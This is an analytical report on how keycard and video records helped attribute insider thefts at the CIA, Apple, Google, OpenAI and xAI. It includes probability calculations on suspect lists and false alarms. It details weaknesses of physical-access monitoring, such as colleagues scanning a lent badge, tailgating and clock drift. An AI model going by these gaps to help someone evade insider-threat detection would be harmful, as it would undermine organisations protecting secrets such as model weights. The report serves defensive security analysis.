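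On March 9, 2020, the jury convicted Schulte of making false statements and of contempt of court but could not agree on the theft, and Judge Paul Crotty declared a mistrial. According to the blog, the prosecution failed to present the technical evidence clearly and spent too long on Schulte's quarrels at work, which may have encouraged some jurors to think that a colleague had framed him. The other jurors also complained that one member was not deliberating with them, and a second had outside information about the case. The deadlock is therefore poor evidence that the badge records were unconvincing. It does suggest that a timeline that seems obvious to investigators can leave jurors with basic questions about what an entry means.

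A second jury convicted Schulte on eight counts on July 13, 2022, including illegally gathering and transmitting the stolen files. Jurors do not give reasons, so the badge records' influence on the verdict is unknown. In 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for these convictions, his 2020 convictions, and his convictions on child pornography charges at a third trial in 2023.

Schulte stood out for reasons other than the records, but the records narrowed the field of suspects unusually well because the act was tied to one workstation, in a room with controlled entry, at a known minute, after everyone else had gone home.

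### Xiaolang Zhang and Apple's car project

Apple's investigation began on April 30, 2018, when Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer on the company's self-driving car project, told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his sick mother in China. Later in the meeting, he said that he would be working for XMotors, a Chinese electric-car company. The supervisor found him evasive and asked someone from product security to join them. Apple took back Zhang's two phones and laptop and cut off his badge and network access at once. This account comes from FBI agent Eric Proudfoot's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2018), which gives the prosecution's grounds for an arrest but not the defence's answer.

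The next day Apple began to review Zhang's activity in the project's databases, his movements on campus and the devices he had returned. All three reviews focused on him because the company did not yet know of any theft.

The logs of one confidential database show that Zhang generated 581 rows of activity on Saturday, April 28, compared with 610 in the whole previous month. In another database, he generated 3,390 rows on April 28 and 29, compared with 1,484 between July 2017 and March 2018. His daily average over those two days was roughly 300 times the earlier one. Each row is a log entry, not a file, so the figures do not measure how much he took, but Proudfoot describes the activity as bulk searches and targeted downloading.

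Keycard and video records showed that Zhang was on the campus at about 21:14 on the same Saturday. The cameras showed him entering the project's software and hardware labs and leaving less than an hour later with a computer keyboard, some cables and a large box. According to the affidavit, both the visit and the network activity broke company policy. The visit stood out because Zhang had been on paternity leave until that day; an engineer visiting the lab on a Saturday evening would not normally attract much attention.

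Apple's video footage was a useful addition to its badge data because it confirmed who was using the card. Someone else can scan an employee's card, as a colleague did for the Google engineer Linwei Ding. The footage also showed the box, which a door reader would not have recorded.

### A denial and an admission

Apple interviewed Zhang again on May 2. He denied coming onto the campus during his leave or removing any Apple property. The interviewers then told him they knew he had been there on the evening of April 28. He withdrew his denials and admitted the visit.

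If the interviewers had shown Zhang the badge record first, he could have fitted his story to it, perhaps by saying he had come in to collect a keyboard. Because he answered first, the record showed that he had said something false about a point he could hardly have forgotten. The false answer did not prove theft, since an innocent employee might also lie about breaking the rules on leave, but it gave Apple good reason to question him further.

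Zhang also admitted that he had taken data from the databases during his leave and transferred it wirelessly to his wife's laptop. Before the leave, he said, he had removed two circuit boards and a server from the hardware lab. He said he wanted to study the data and thought the hardware might help him in a new job within Apple. He left to fetch the laptop and returned in less than an hour.

The keycard record led to the laptop, which was much better evidence of theft. The laptop's system logs recorded wireless transfers on April 29 and 30, and one folder held about 40 gigabytes of data. Apple's forensic team told the FBI that about 60% of the data on the machine was "highly problematic". The criminal charge rested on a single file from the laptop, a 25-page document containing the electrical schematics of a circuit board.

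### If Zhang had not resigned

If Apple had first learned of the theft from files turning up at a competitor, it might have had to look for the thief among thousands of employees. Of its more than 135,000 full-time employees, about 5,000 were officially cleared to know about the project, and about 2,700 could open one or more of the databases.

Keycard records would have ruled out very few of those 2,700 people. Staff reached the databases through a VPN, so they could download the files from off campus, and the affidavit does not connect the visit to the labs with any particular download. Other engineers were also there that Saturday evening. Zhang told Apple that colleagues had shown him a proprietary chip during his visit.

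The database logs would have been a better place to start, because Zhang used his own account. But Proudfoot compares Zhang only with his own past. To search among 2,700 people, Apple would have needed to know how often the others had a weekend like his. If one in a hundred had one in a given year (an invented rate), a search of that year's logs would turn up about 27 people, most or all of them innocent. The innocent ones might have been preparing for a design review or catching up after a holiday. Zhang's weekend looked so different from theirs because he resigned two days later.

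The records quickly confirmed Apple's suspicion of Zhang. The company went from vague unease about him to an admission in two days.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer in the OpenAI microphone case, joined the company in July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations remain untested. Although OpenAI saw no sign that he took model weights, the case is relevant because it shows how investigators connected an act inside a frontier developer to one of its own staff.

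The investigation started with a thumb-sized circuit board that had a microphone and a memory card. According to Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, the board's firmware (the program that runs on it) dated from September 28, and staff found the board on September 30. If the firmware date was right and nobody updated the program after installing the board, someone put it behind a television within roughly those two days. OpenAI estimated that this happened around September 28.

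According to Gioino's account of the FBI affidavit, the cameras outside the room recorded Alfozan nearby on ten days in September, while ABC News reported only half a dozen occasions. On September 28, he was there from 14:18 to 18:30.

The published accounts do not give how many other employees the cameras recorded in the same place, so it is hard to tell how strong this evidence is. If Alfozan's desk was around the corner, being recorded there on ten days in a month would be unremarkable. But he had no obvious business in the room itself, since only executives and their assistants could book it.

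Neither Gioino, ABC News nor the U.S. Department of Justice mentions keycard records in describing the complaint. The complaint may still refer to them, and investigators may have them but not have needed them to justify an arrest. Keycard records would probably have added little. An entry at the building's front door would show only that an employee had come to work. A reader on the conference room door would have been far more useful, but a rule about who may book a room doesn't mean its door has a reader or even a lock. In the video from October 5, Alfozan was able to walk in.

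### From the device to an account

The remaining evidence came from an internal OpenAI productivity tool. Alfozan allegedly asked it about building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars, including which rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met external partners. The questions ran from August 17 to September 16, according to BBC reporting cited in *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a site that covers AI incidents.

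Staff ask where meetings are all the time, so alerts on such questions would probably flood the security team with false alarms. When Gioino asked, OpenAI had not said whether these questions had alerted anyone before the discovery. They became useful afterwards, when investigators could compare them with one room and one device.

A second set of messages is harder to explain innocently. Between September 24 and 30, someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask for help building, installing and testing a recorder. The complaint does not charge her. Investigators tied the account to Alfozan because it referred to his own chatbot account and the two shared identifiers and IP address patterns.

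On September 27 and 28, prompts from the same account included the recorder's MAC address, an identifying number for network hardware that should normally be unique to each device. OpenAI staff did not find the recorder until September 30, so whoever typed the address on the 27th did not get it from the company's investigation. If the allegation is accurate, the person using the account had access to the device, or to very detailed information about it, before staff found it behind the television.

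This is a far stronger link than a camera sighting in a corridor, because the probability that an unconnected person's account would contain that number by chance is close to zero. But it links the device to an account in somebody else's name, and linking that account to Alfozan depends on the shared identifiers. The CIA investigators faced much the same difficulty with an account whose password many people knew, and they had the vault's badge records to help them.

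OpenAI could also take that step by seeing whether anyone came back for the device. The newly added camera recorded footage at 13:20 on October 5 that, according to the FBI, shows Alfozan checking behind the television.

Alfozan also left a bag in a printer room on October 5. Security staff looked inside and found his wallet, his identification and a second recording board of the same make, which they removed. He told the company that he had lost the bag, collected it the next day, and then sent a list of things he said someone had stolen from it. The list included cash, headphones, sunglasses and a power bank, but not the board. Zhang's denial at Apple similarly left out something that investigators already knew about.

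It is unclear which of these records first led to Alfozan. OpenAI said that its own AI models helped it to work out what the device was, trace its origin and so identify the employee responsible, but it did not say which records the models had available. The cameras, the tool's logs and the device could each have been the starting point. On the published evidence, the attribution relied on software records and video, with no visible contribution from keycards.

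### What the case has not established

Investigators do not know what, if anything, the recorder picked up. OpenAI made a forensic copy of the memory card, but by Gioino's account nobody could recover or decrypt any files on it. In the material released by mid-October, prosecutors had not alleged a motive or direction by a foreign government, according to Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*.

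The family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia are consistent with both sides' accounts of Alfozan's travel plans. Prosecutors said he had been days away from fleeing. His lawyers replied that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation and intended to spend his paternity leave there, as reported in ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026).

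On October 19 the judge ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on November 6 to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Wall Street Journal. The court has set the trial for January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

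On November 24 the same judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, over the prosecution's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The defence had said in its motion that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

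## How far can keycard records be trusted?

The badge records that investigators relied on in the Schulte and Zhang cases seem to have been accurate. But badge records at Google wrongly showed Linwei Ding, a software engineer, at his office in the United States on three days in December 2023. He was in China, and a colleague had scanned his badge for him.

### Linwei Ding's badge

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres, and the job gave him permission to read confidential files about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading such files to a personal cloud account on May 21, 2022, and had uploaded more than 1,000 by the following spring. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen secrets as designs for AI chips, the systems built around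 them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but does not mention model weights.

Google learned of these events in a different order from the one in which they happened:

| Event | Date | When Google found out |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads of more than 1,000 files to a personal account | May 2022 to spring 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |
| Ding's pitch to investors in Beijing as head of his own company | November 24, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |
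| Uploads of more files to a second personal account, from China | December 2, 2023 | By December 8, 2023 |
| A colleague's scans of Ding's badge | December 4, 6 and 8, 2023 | About December 29, 2023 |

At the time, the company already collected badge times and locations, the network addresses of logins, and two-factor authentication logs in one database, which software and analysts reviewed regularly. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another, the system would generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. The indictment does not say whether this ever happened with Ding. The system needed both a badge scan and a login to generate the signal, and the only upload from China that the indictment dates was on a Saturday, two days before the first scan.

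After Google noticed that upload, an investigator questioned Ding about it on December 8. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. His colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office that same day, so by that evening the door record made it look as though Ding had come to work three times that week.

Ding resigned on December 26. About three days later, Google learned of the Beijing pitch, suspended his network access and searched his past activity. The search uncovered his earlier uploads, which had begun nineteen months before. Investigators also saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on footage from the building's entrance. The employee said Ding had asked for the scans to make it seem he was working from the office while he travelled.

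Both discoveries were possible only because Google still had the old records. If its cameras had overwritten their footage after two weeks, the company would have had three ordinary badge entries and no way to see who made them. The scans also showed that Ding was hiding his absence, but they were weaker evidence of theft than they might seem, because an employee might do the same to take an unapproved holiday.

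A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stood. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

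The August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but Google still took nineteen months to find it.

Once Google suspected Ding, it had only one person's history to search. If it had started with the stolen files, it would have had a huge number of possible suspects. The government counted 1,255 transferred documents, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, and the trial concerned 105 of them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports the defence's argument that more than 160,000 employees could open many of those 105. Ding's lawyers had a reason to stress that number, since they were arguing that Google had not kept the documents secret. But even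 if door records could have ruled out nine in ten of those employees, more than 16,000 would have remained.

### How errors change the list of suspects

Keycard records can show someone in the building who wasn't there, or miss someone who was. If the theft took place on site, a missing entry is the more serious error because it can remove the thief from the list of suspects, while a false entry only adds a name. If the thief worked remotely, a false entry can protect them by placing them in the building. Ding's badge record for December 4 would have looked like an alibi if someone had copied a file over a connection from abroad that day.

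In the earlier example of a theft on a floor with 300 authorised people, the records placed 40 of them there at the time. If there is a 5% chance that the thief's entry is missing from the records, each of the 40 has about a 2.4% chance of being the thief. If the chance of a missing entry is 20%, the figure for each of the 40 only falls to 2.0%, but the chance that the thief is among the other 260 people rises from 5% to 20%. So an investigator with poor door data can still use it to decide whom to look at first, but shouldn't use it to rule anyone out.

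### People who follow others through a door

The most familiar cause of a missing entry record is a colleague holding the door. How often this happens varies with the building, the door and the time of day, so an investigator should measure the rate at the door in question. Suppose a camera above the north entrance shows 412 people going in one day, while the reader recorded 391 entries. Then 21 people, or about 5%, came in without a record. Logins provide a second estimate. If 600 people logged in at office keyboards that day and 24 of them had no keycard record of entering, the estimated rate is 4%, although a few of the 24 logins may have been made by someone using a colleague's account.

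These rates are averages for ordinary staff. A thief may have more reason than others to avoid leaving an entry, so in the calculation it is safer to treat the measured rate as the minimum probability that the records would miss the thief.

After an event, video is the best way to fill gaps in keycard records, because it shows everyone who came through the door, whether or not they used a card. But cameras may not cover every entrance. Google had them on most of its building entry points, according to the indictment. Someone also has to recognise the faces, which is easy when checking for one named person but slow when identifying everyone who entered a large office. And a camera at the entrance doesn't show which desk a person went to.

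Exit records can help too. In the burglary that Mavroeidis and colleagues staged in Oslo, an exit record exposed the thief, who had entered using a colleague's card.

### Lent cards

When someone enters with a borrowed card, the record can wrongly show the card's owner inside and omit the borrower. In Ding's case, the colleague who scanned his card worked there and did not need Ding's card to get in, so the scans created a false entry for Ding without necessarily hiding anyone else.

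A biometric reader compares a person's fingerprint, face or iris with a stored template, so it links the entry to a physical person as well as a card. The reader can still let in the wrong person (a false match) or turn away the right one (a false non-match).

The risk of a false match depends on how many templates the reader searches. Suppose the chance that one person's face matches another's template is f. If people present a card and the reader compares their face only with the cardholder's template, the chance that a borrowed card works is f. If they present no card and the reader searches the templates of all N enrolled people, the chance that an outsider matches at least one of them is

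1 − (1 − f)^N ≈ N × f

If a face reader had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly matching a person to any one employee (an invented rate), comparing that person with all 3,000 enrolled staff would raise the chance of a false match to about 0.3%. That is 3,000 times the risk of checking the face only against the card presented. The false match would also put an innocent employee's name in the log. For an investigator, a reader that checks the face against the card is therefore much better than one that replaces the card.

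False non-matches are likely to be more frequent than false matches. If a biometric reader rejects 1% of the 1,800 people who come in each day, a guard has to admit 18 people by hand, and the record of who they were depends on the guard's notes. The reader also doesn't stop a second person from walking in behind the first.

### Missing exits, wrong clocks and old card tables

Without exit records, the list in the example might grow from 40 names to 180, and each person's chance of being the thief would fall from 2.4% to about 0.5%.

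One remedy is anti-passback, a rule that a card used to enter must be used to exit before it can be used to enter again. Strict versions keep the door locked when a card breaks the rule, while lenient ones open it and log the violation. Either way, the investigator gets a matching entry and exit for most visits. Two entries with no exit between them suggest that the owner left without scanning or that somebody else used the card.

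The rule requires readers on both sides of every door, and people must still be able to get out freely in a fire. After a drill, the system may list hundreds of people as inside when they are standing in the car park. An administrator has to reset their status, and the true exit times for that part of the day are lost. The rule also doesn't check who is holding the card, so it would not by itself have exposed the scans of Ding's badge.

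Clock errors usually add fewer names. If the investigator allows for an error of δ minutes at each end of the window, the list grows by

extra names ≈ δ × (departures per minute + arrivals per minute)

If one person leaves the floor every minute in the early evening and one arrives every five minutes, a five-minute allowance adds about six names to the original 40.

An organisation can reduce differences between the clocks in its door controllers and computers by synchronising them all to the same time source. But a door controller's clock may drift if the controller loses its network connection, until it reconnects, so the investigator should also ask for the log of clock corrections.

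The last common error is in the table that links cards to people. Suppose card 20417 belonged to one engineer until March and to another from April. An investigator who finds that the card was used during a February theft and looks it up in today's table will attribute the entry to the second engineer instead of the first. Storing the dates on which each person held each card prevents this, because every entry can then be matched to the holder on that day.

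Even a dated table depends on someone updating it promptly. Temporary cards are especially prone to error, because reception staff may hand the same one to several people in a week and write the names in a separate book. An investigator can roughly gauge the table's accuracy by counting entries that cannot be right, such as those dated before a person's first day or after their last. This count will understate the errors, since most wrong names will belong to people who did work there at the time.

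### Alarms from door records alone

An investigator with a known theft and a short list of suspects can check for all of these errors. Checking is much harder for software that monitors door records continuously and must detect problems on its own.

Cheh, Thakore and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven Model-based Detection of Malicious Insiders via Physical Access Logs*, tried to detect malicious insiders from records of people's movements in railway transit stations. Their framework uses what it learns about the system and its users from past access records to select a suitable model of how people normally move. It then uses that model and knowledge of the building's layout to look for malicious behaviour in new movements.

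A simple movement model might record how often a technician goes from each room to every other room. Suppose the technician passes through three doors, and the model gives these moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.002. The probability of the whole route is their product, 0.0001. The software raises an alarm if this probability is below a set threshold. The building's layout also matters, because an unlikely route to a control room is more worrying than an unlikely route to a kitchen. Checking the records against the layout can also reveal a missing record, when two successive entries are at doors that no single corridor connects.

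The study has the advantage of using real movements, unlike the invented embassy data and the scripted Oslo burglary, but the abstract does not specify whether the malicious behaviour in the tests was real or simulated. The abstract calls the framework effective but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and a security team would need both to decide whether to use it. The results also might not apply to an AI developer, because station staff probably have more regular routes than researchers, who may work late for a week before a deadline and then stay at home for two days.

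Rules that flag contradictions, like those in the Oslo study, aren't set off just because an employee works strange hours. But they are very sensitive to errors in the door data. Suppose 1,800 people come to an office each day and log in there, and 5% of them have no entry record because someone held the door for them. A rule that flags every office login without an entry record would raise 90 false alarms a day.

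### Thirty alarms a day

Even a seemingly accurate system produces mostly false alarms when real thefts are rare. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, and its software wrongly flags 1% of innocent people each day. That is 30 alarms a day, or 7,500 in a working year of 250 days. Suppose also that there is one real theft that year, confined to a single day, and that the software has a 90% chance of flagging the thief on that day. The probability that any given alarm is the real one is then

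0.9 ÷ (7,500 + 0.9) ≈ 0.012%

or about 1 in 8,300.

If the false alarms fell at random, about 92% of staff would set off at least one during the year. In practice, people with irregular hours would probably set them off repeatedly and could come under suspicion for no good reason.

One analyst could review thirty alarms a day in seven and a half hours, at fifteen minutes each, and a frontier developer could easily afford that. Recognizing a real theft among them is harder, because an employee who steals files may have the same ordinary explanation for being in the office at 22:00 as dozens of colleagues the analyst has already cleared that month. After several thousand harmless late evenings, the analyst would also reasonably expect the next one to be harmless.

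For one alarm in ten to be real, the software could raise only about nine false alarms a year. Three thousand people working 250 days each make 750,000 person-days a year, so the software could wrongly flag someone only about once every 83,000 person-days. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.0012%, roughly 800 times lower than 1%. Door records alone are very unlikely to achieve a rate that low, because people so often hold doors and forget cards.

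Requiring a person to trigger both a door alarm and a network alarm on the same day reduces false alarms, but the two kinds of alarm aren't independent. Someone who stays late to finish a project is likely to trigger both. If each alarm has a 1% false-alarm rate and 20% of the people with a false door alarm also have a false network alarm, 1,500 false alarms a year remain. If the alarms were independent, there would be only 75, or 0.01% of person-days. The combined system also catches fewer thieves, because it misses anyone who triggers only one alarm. If each detector catches 90% of thieves and their misses are independent, the pair catches 81%.

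### When the day is known

The same software is far more useful once investigators know when a theft happened. Suppose they find that one of the 3,000 employees copied a file on March 12, and they look at that day's alarms. The software has a 90% chance of having flagged the thief and a 1% chance of having flagged any particular innocent person, so the likelihood ratio for an alarm is 90. The odds for each person on the list are then

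90 × (1 ÷ 2,999) ≈ 0.03

which gives each a probability of about 3%, or 1 in 34.

Before the theft came to light, an alarm had only a 1 in 8,300 chance of being real. Knowing which of the 250 working days to examine improves those odds roughly 250-fold, with the same door data and software. The investigators also have only about 30 people to look into, and only once, so they can spend hours on each. They can watch the footage, check who held which card and ask colleagues whether anyone lent theirs.

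Something else has to reveal the theft first, though. In Ding's case, Google noticed an upload and later heard about his company. By then Google had a name and a few dates, so its investigators could compare one engineer's badge scans with footage from one entrance instead of checking every employee's scans against the cameras every day.

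## What changes when the suspect is allowed to use the weights?

Linwei Ding had permission to read the files he took from Google, so a login under his own name was not a sign of theft. Similarly, if an engineer who is authorised to read model weights copies them at the usual desk and hour, the door and login records agree, and a rule that flags contradictions between them will not detect the theft.

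Agreement between the keycard records and the system logs isn't evidence of innocence either. Suppose 95% of honest staff who log in at the office on a given day have a matching keycard entry, and the other 5% followed a colleague in without swiping. A thief who comes to work as usual also has a 95% chance of a match. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, so a match makes nobody more or less suspicious.

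Unlike in a case involving a borrowed login, the log probably contains the thief's real name, but among many others. If 40 engineers read the weights in one week for their work and one of them also kept a copy, the investigator has to work out which of the reads was the theft. The investigator can't do that from door records, because none of the 40 would deny having been at work.

### When almost everyone is present

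In the earlier example, 300 people had access to a floor and the door records placed 40 of them there in the early evening. Suppose instead that someone used the shared account at 11:00 on an ordinary Tuesday to copy the weights, which all 300 may read, and that the records place 255 of them on the floor. The chance that the thief appears in the records is still 0.95. But about 254 of the 299 innocent people appear too, so the chance for an innocent person is about 0.85:

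likelihood ratio = 0.95 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.1

The probability of being the thief rises from 0.33% to about 0.37% for each of the 255 people. For the early evening, records from the same door readers put it at 2.4% for each person on the list.

Better door readers would hardly help. Even if they never missed anyone, the likelihood ratio could not exceed

1 ÷ (share of innocent people who were present)

which is about 1.18 here, or a probability of 0.39% each.

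The number of people who can read the weights matters much more. In this table, about 85% of the group is always at the office:

| People who can read the weights | People the records place at the office | Probability for each before the door records | Probability for each person present | Probability for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 255 | 0.33% | 0.37% | 0.11% |
| 60 | 51 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.56% |
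| 12 | 10 | 8.3% | 9.5% | 2.5% |

Restricting access from 300 people to 12 raises the starting probability of guilt for each person with access 25-fold. The door records then raise that probability by about an eighth, whatever the size of the group.

### How many people can reach the weights, and from where

No frontier developer appears to have published how many of its staff can read the full weights, so it is unclear which row of the table is closest to reality. One of the few related public statements comes from xAI, the developer of Grok. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI said it had restricted Grok's model code and its data-centre specifications to a small group of engineers and executives, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article on the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. That statement concerns code, not weights, and xAI had a reason to make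 the group sound small, since it had to show the court that it protected its secrets. RAND expected more people to need a model's architecture than its weights, but gave no figure for either.

There is slightly more information about where developers keep the weights. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on protecting AI developers from hostile states, said developers tend to store them in data centres. Thiergart said some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to scale this back. These were an outsider's impressions from May 2025, and practice may well have changed since.

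If the weights are on a laptop, its owner can take them home and the office door record will look the same as on any other evening. If they are in a data centre, the office readers don't record who enters that building. Thiergart thought it would be hard to bring the office and the data centre together, because frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert.

Office door records can still be useful when the weights are stored far away, but that depends on where the person was typing, which only some logs show. If the session came from a fixed workstation on the third floor, as the commands did in the Schulte case, the third-floor door records are relevant even if the file was a thousand miles away. If it came from a laptop, the user could have been at a desk, at home or in a hotel.

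Joining the data centre's own door records to the engineers' logins wouldn't help either, because the two normally have almost no names in common.

Remote work also makes a missing keycard entry less informative. If half the engineers work from home on a Friday, a missing entry that day barely distinguishes one engineer from another.

Door records can still help a little when the log shows that the session came from outside the office. Suppose that on the Tuesday in the example, the copying came over a home internet connection. The thief is then probably one of the 45 people whom the records do not place in the building, and each of them has about a 2.1% chance of being the thief (95% shared among 45). That is nearly six times the chance for each of the 255 when the copying happened on the floor. This evidence gets weaker as more people work from home. The log of the remote connection would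 also usually include an account name, which is a better lead than a list of people who weren't at the office.

### Xuechen Li and xAI

In two recent disputes, AI companies accused people of taking material that their jobs had allowed them to use. Software records seem to have raised the suspicion in both cases, and neither company's published account of the discovery mentions keycard records.

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, in August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li helped to develop and train Grok and had access to components across the company's entire technology stack. The company alleges that on July 25 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage under his personal control. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI, and on his last day, August 1, he signed a statement that he had returned everything.

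xAI says it discovered the copying on August 11, during a routine review of logs from software that detects and prevents data exfiltration. By then 17 days had passed since the alleged copying and ten since Li had left. If the company had reviewed his recent transfers when he resigned, it might have found them while he still worked there.

Keycard records would have added very little. Li was using a company laptop and had permission to open the company's files. Door records for Friday, July 25 would have indicated only whether Li was at work or at home. The exfiltration software was more useful because it recorded that the files had gone to an unauthorized location.

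Those logs showed that data had left the laptop but not what happened to it afterwards. The company alleges that Li admitted the copying in two meetings with his lawyer present and in a handwritten statement, but that the passwords he later supplied did not open the main account he had used. It also alleges that he had deleted logs, so some evidence normally found on the laptop was missing.

The public allegations against Li do not describe a theft of model weights. The complaint lists weights among the kinds of information that xAI protects as trade secrets, but does not mention them when it describes what Li took. Later accounts concern source code. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), for example, describes the upload of the company's entire code base to a personal cloud account.

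Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order against Li on September 2, 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required him to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from generative-AI work at any competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue an order but was concerned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. A temporary restraining order is preliminary and doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

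According to Beck Reed Riden's summary of Li's account, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. OpenAI withdrew its job offer and says he never joined.

xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI failed. Lin dismissed it for good on June 15, 2026, because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that its engineers knew he might have, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was the only defendant in that case, so the ruling did not settle whether Li took the files. The newspaper mentions no outcome in the case against him or in the criminal investigation.

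The lawsuit also includes a smaller allegation that one former employee tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data centres after starting work at OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service. That person no longer had permission, so the attempt conflicted with the access records, unlike Li's alleged copying a week before he left.

### OpenAI and the device files

OpenAI made a similar accusation in October 2026, during a case that Apple had brought against it in July over hardware secrets. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI accuses a man it hired from Apple of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased product to personal accounts. He stayed at OpenAI for six months, then returned to Apple. OpenAI does not allege that he took weights. *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (Bot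 Mutiny, 2026) lists the alleged contents of the files as images of the device, engineering and manufacturing data, supplier information, and reports on how to coat and seal its parts.

The allegation rests on a forensic investigation that, according to the court filing, arose from Apple's lawsuit. The man's last day at OpenAI was June 2, so the company started investigating at least a month after he left, and only because of a lawsuit about something else.

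Some of the files went out just after midnight Singapore time on that last day. An alert for unusual hours might have caught this if it used Singapore time. In San Francisco it was just after 09:00 on Monday, when many people are sending files. A door reader in California would not have helped if the sender was in Asia.

Apple denies the claims. Stanciuc reports that Apple's lawyers said they had found no OpenAI files on its servers and that the phone numbers OpenAI had named did not match the employee's work number. The dispute over phone numbers illustrates that software records, like keycard records, have to be matched to a person. That match can be wrong, as it can be when a table of card numbers is out of date.

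In October, OpenAI asked only for time to investigate and perhaps bring claims later. It seems to have gone further since. On November 29, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Accuses Apple of Using Former OpenAI Employee to Access Unreleased Device* described a complaint in which OpenAI accuses Apple of using the man to obtain OpenAI's plans. Apple's own case will probably go to trial in October 2027.

Both companies found the alleged transfers only after the person had left. These cases may not be typical, since a transfer that nobody notices doesn't lead to a lawsuit. An AI company is also unlikely to discover a theft by studying a rival's products. Beck Reed Riden argue that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether a particular stolen file shaped a rival's model, whereas a company can learn that its customer list was stolen when the customers start getting calls.

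### Where door records are still strong

The door record may be the best evidence available for technicians, cleaners and visitors, who can enter a room full of machines but may never log in to one.

Suppose 40 people have cards that open a data hall, and a storage drive goes offline at 02:10 and is later found missing. The door records show three people in the hall around that time. If the chance that the records would show the thief is again 0.95, the probability that each of the three is the thief rises from 2.5% to about 32%, a likelihood ratio of about 18. The records are much more informative here than on an office floor because the hall is nearly empty most of the time.

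Keycard records are more useful when the investigator can compare them with a list of repair jobs. A technician with an order to replace a fan in the relevant row of servers had a reason to be there, while one with no job in the hall that night would need to explain the visit. Cleaners' records need more careful reading, because a cleaner who is in the hall every night at two would have been there on the night of the theft whether guilty or not. Visitors may have no card of their own, so the entry may show their escort's name, and the visitor's own name will be in a book at reception.

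Stolen hardware also has to leave the building, so investigators can look for a second time, when the thief left. If the drive disappeared at 02:10 and one of the three people left at 02:25, the footage from that exit is the obvious place to start. Xiaolang Zhang admitted removing circuit boards and a server from Apple's hardware lab, and objects of that size are much easier to catch on camera than a file transfer. Someone who steals a drive may still not have a usable model, because the contents may be encrypted or include only part of the weights.

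Door records can also help show whether someone borrowed a colleague's login, even if the account's owner was authorised to use the weights. An engineer whose account copied the weights may say that somebody else was using it. Suppose the copying was done at an office workstation, and the engineer is in the building on 85% of weekday mornings but only 3% of evenings. If the copying happened in the morning and the engineer's card was inside, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 (0.95 ÷ 0.85), so the record is almost no evidence against the engineer's claim. At 22:00 the ratio would be about 32 (0.95 ÷ 0.03), which is strong evidence against it.

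The same record can protect an honest engineer whom the login alone would implicate. If the card shows no entry that evening, the likelihood ratio is about 0.05 (0.05 ÷ 0.97), so the odds that the engineer made the copy fall roughly twentyfold.

### What is still informative about an authorised user

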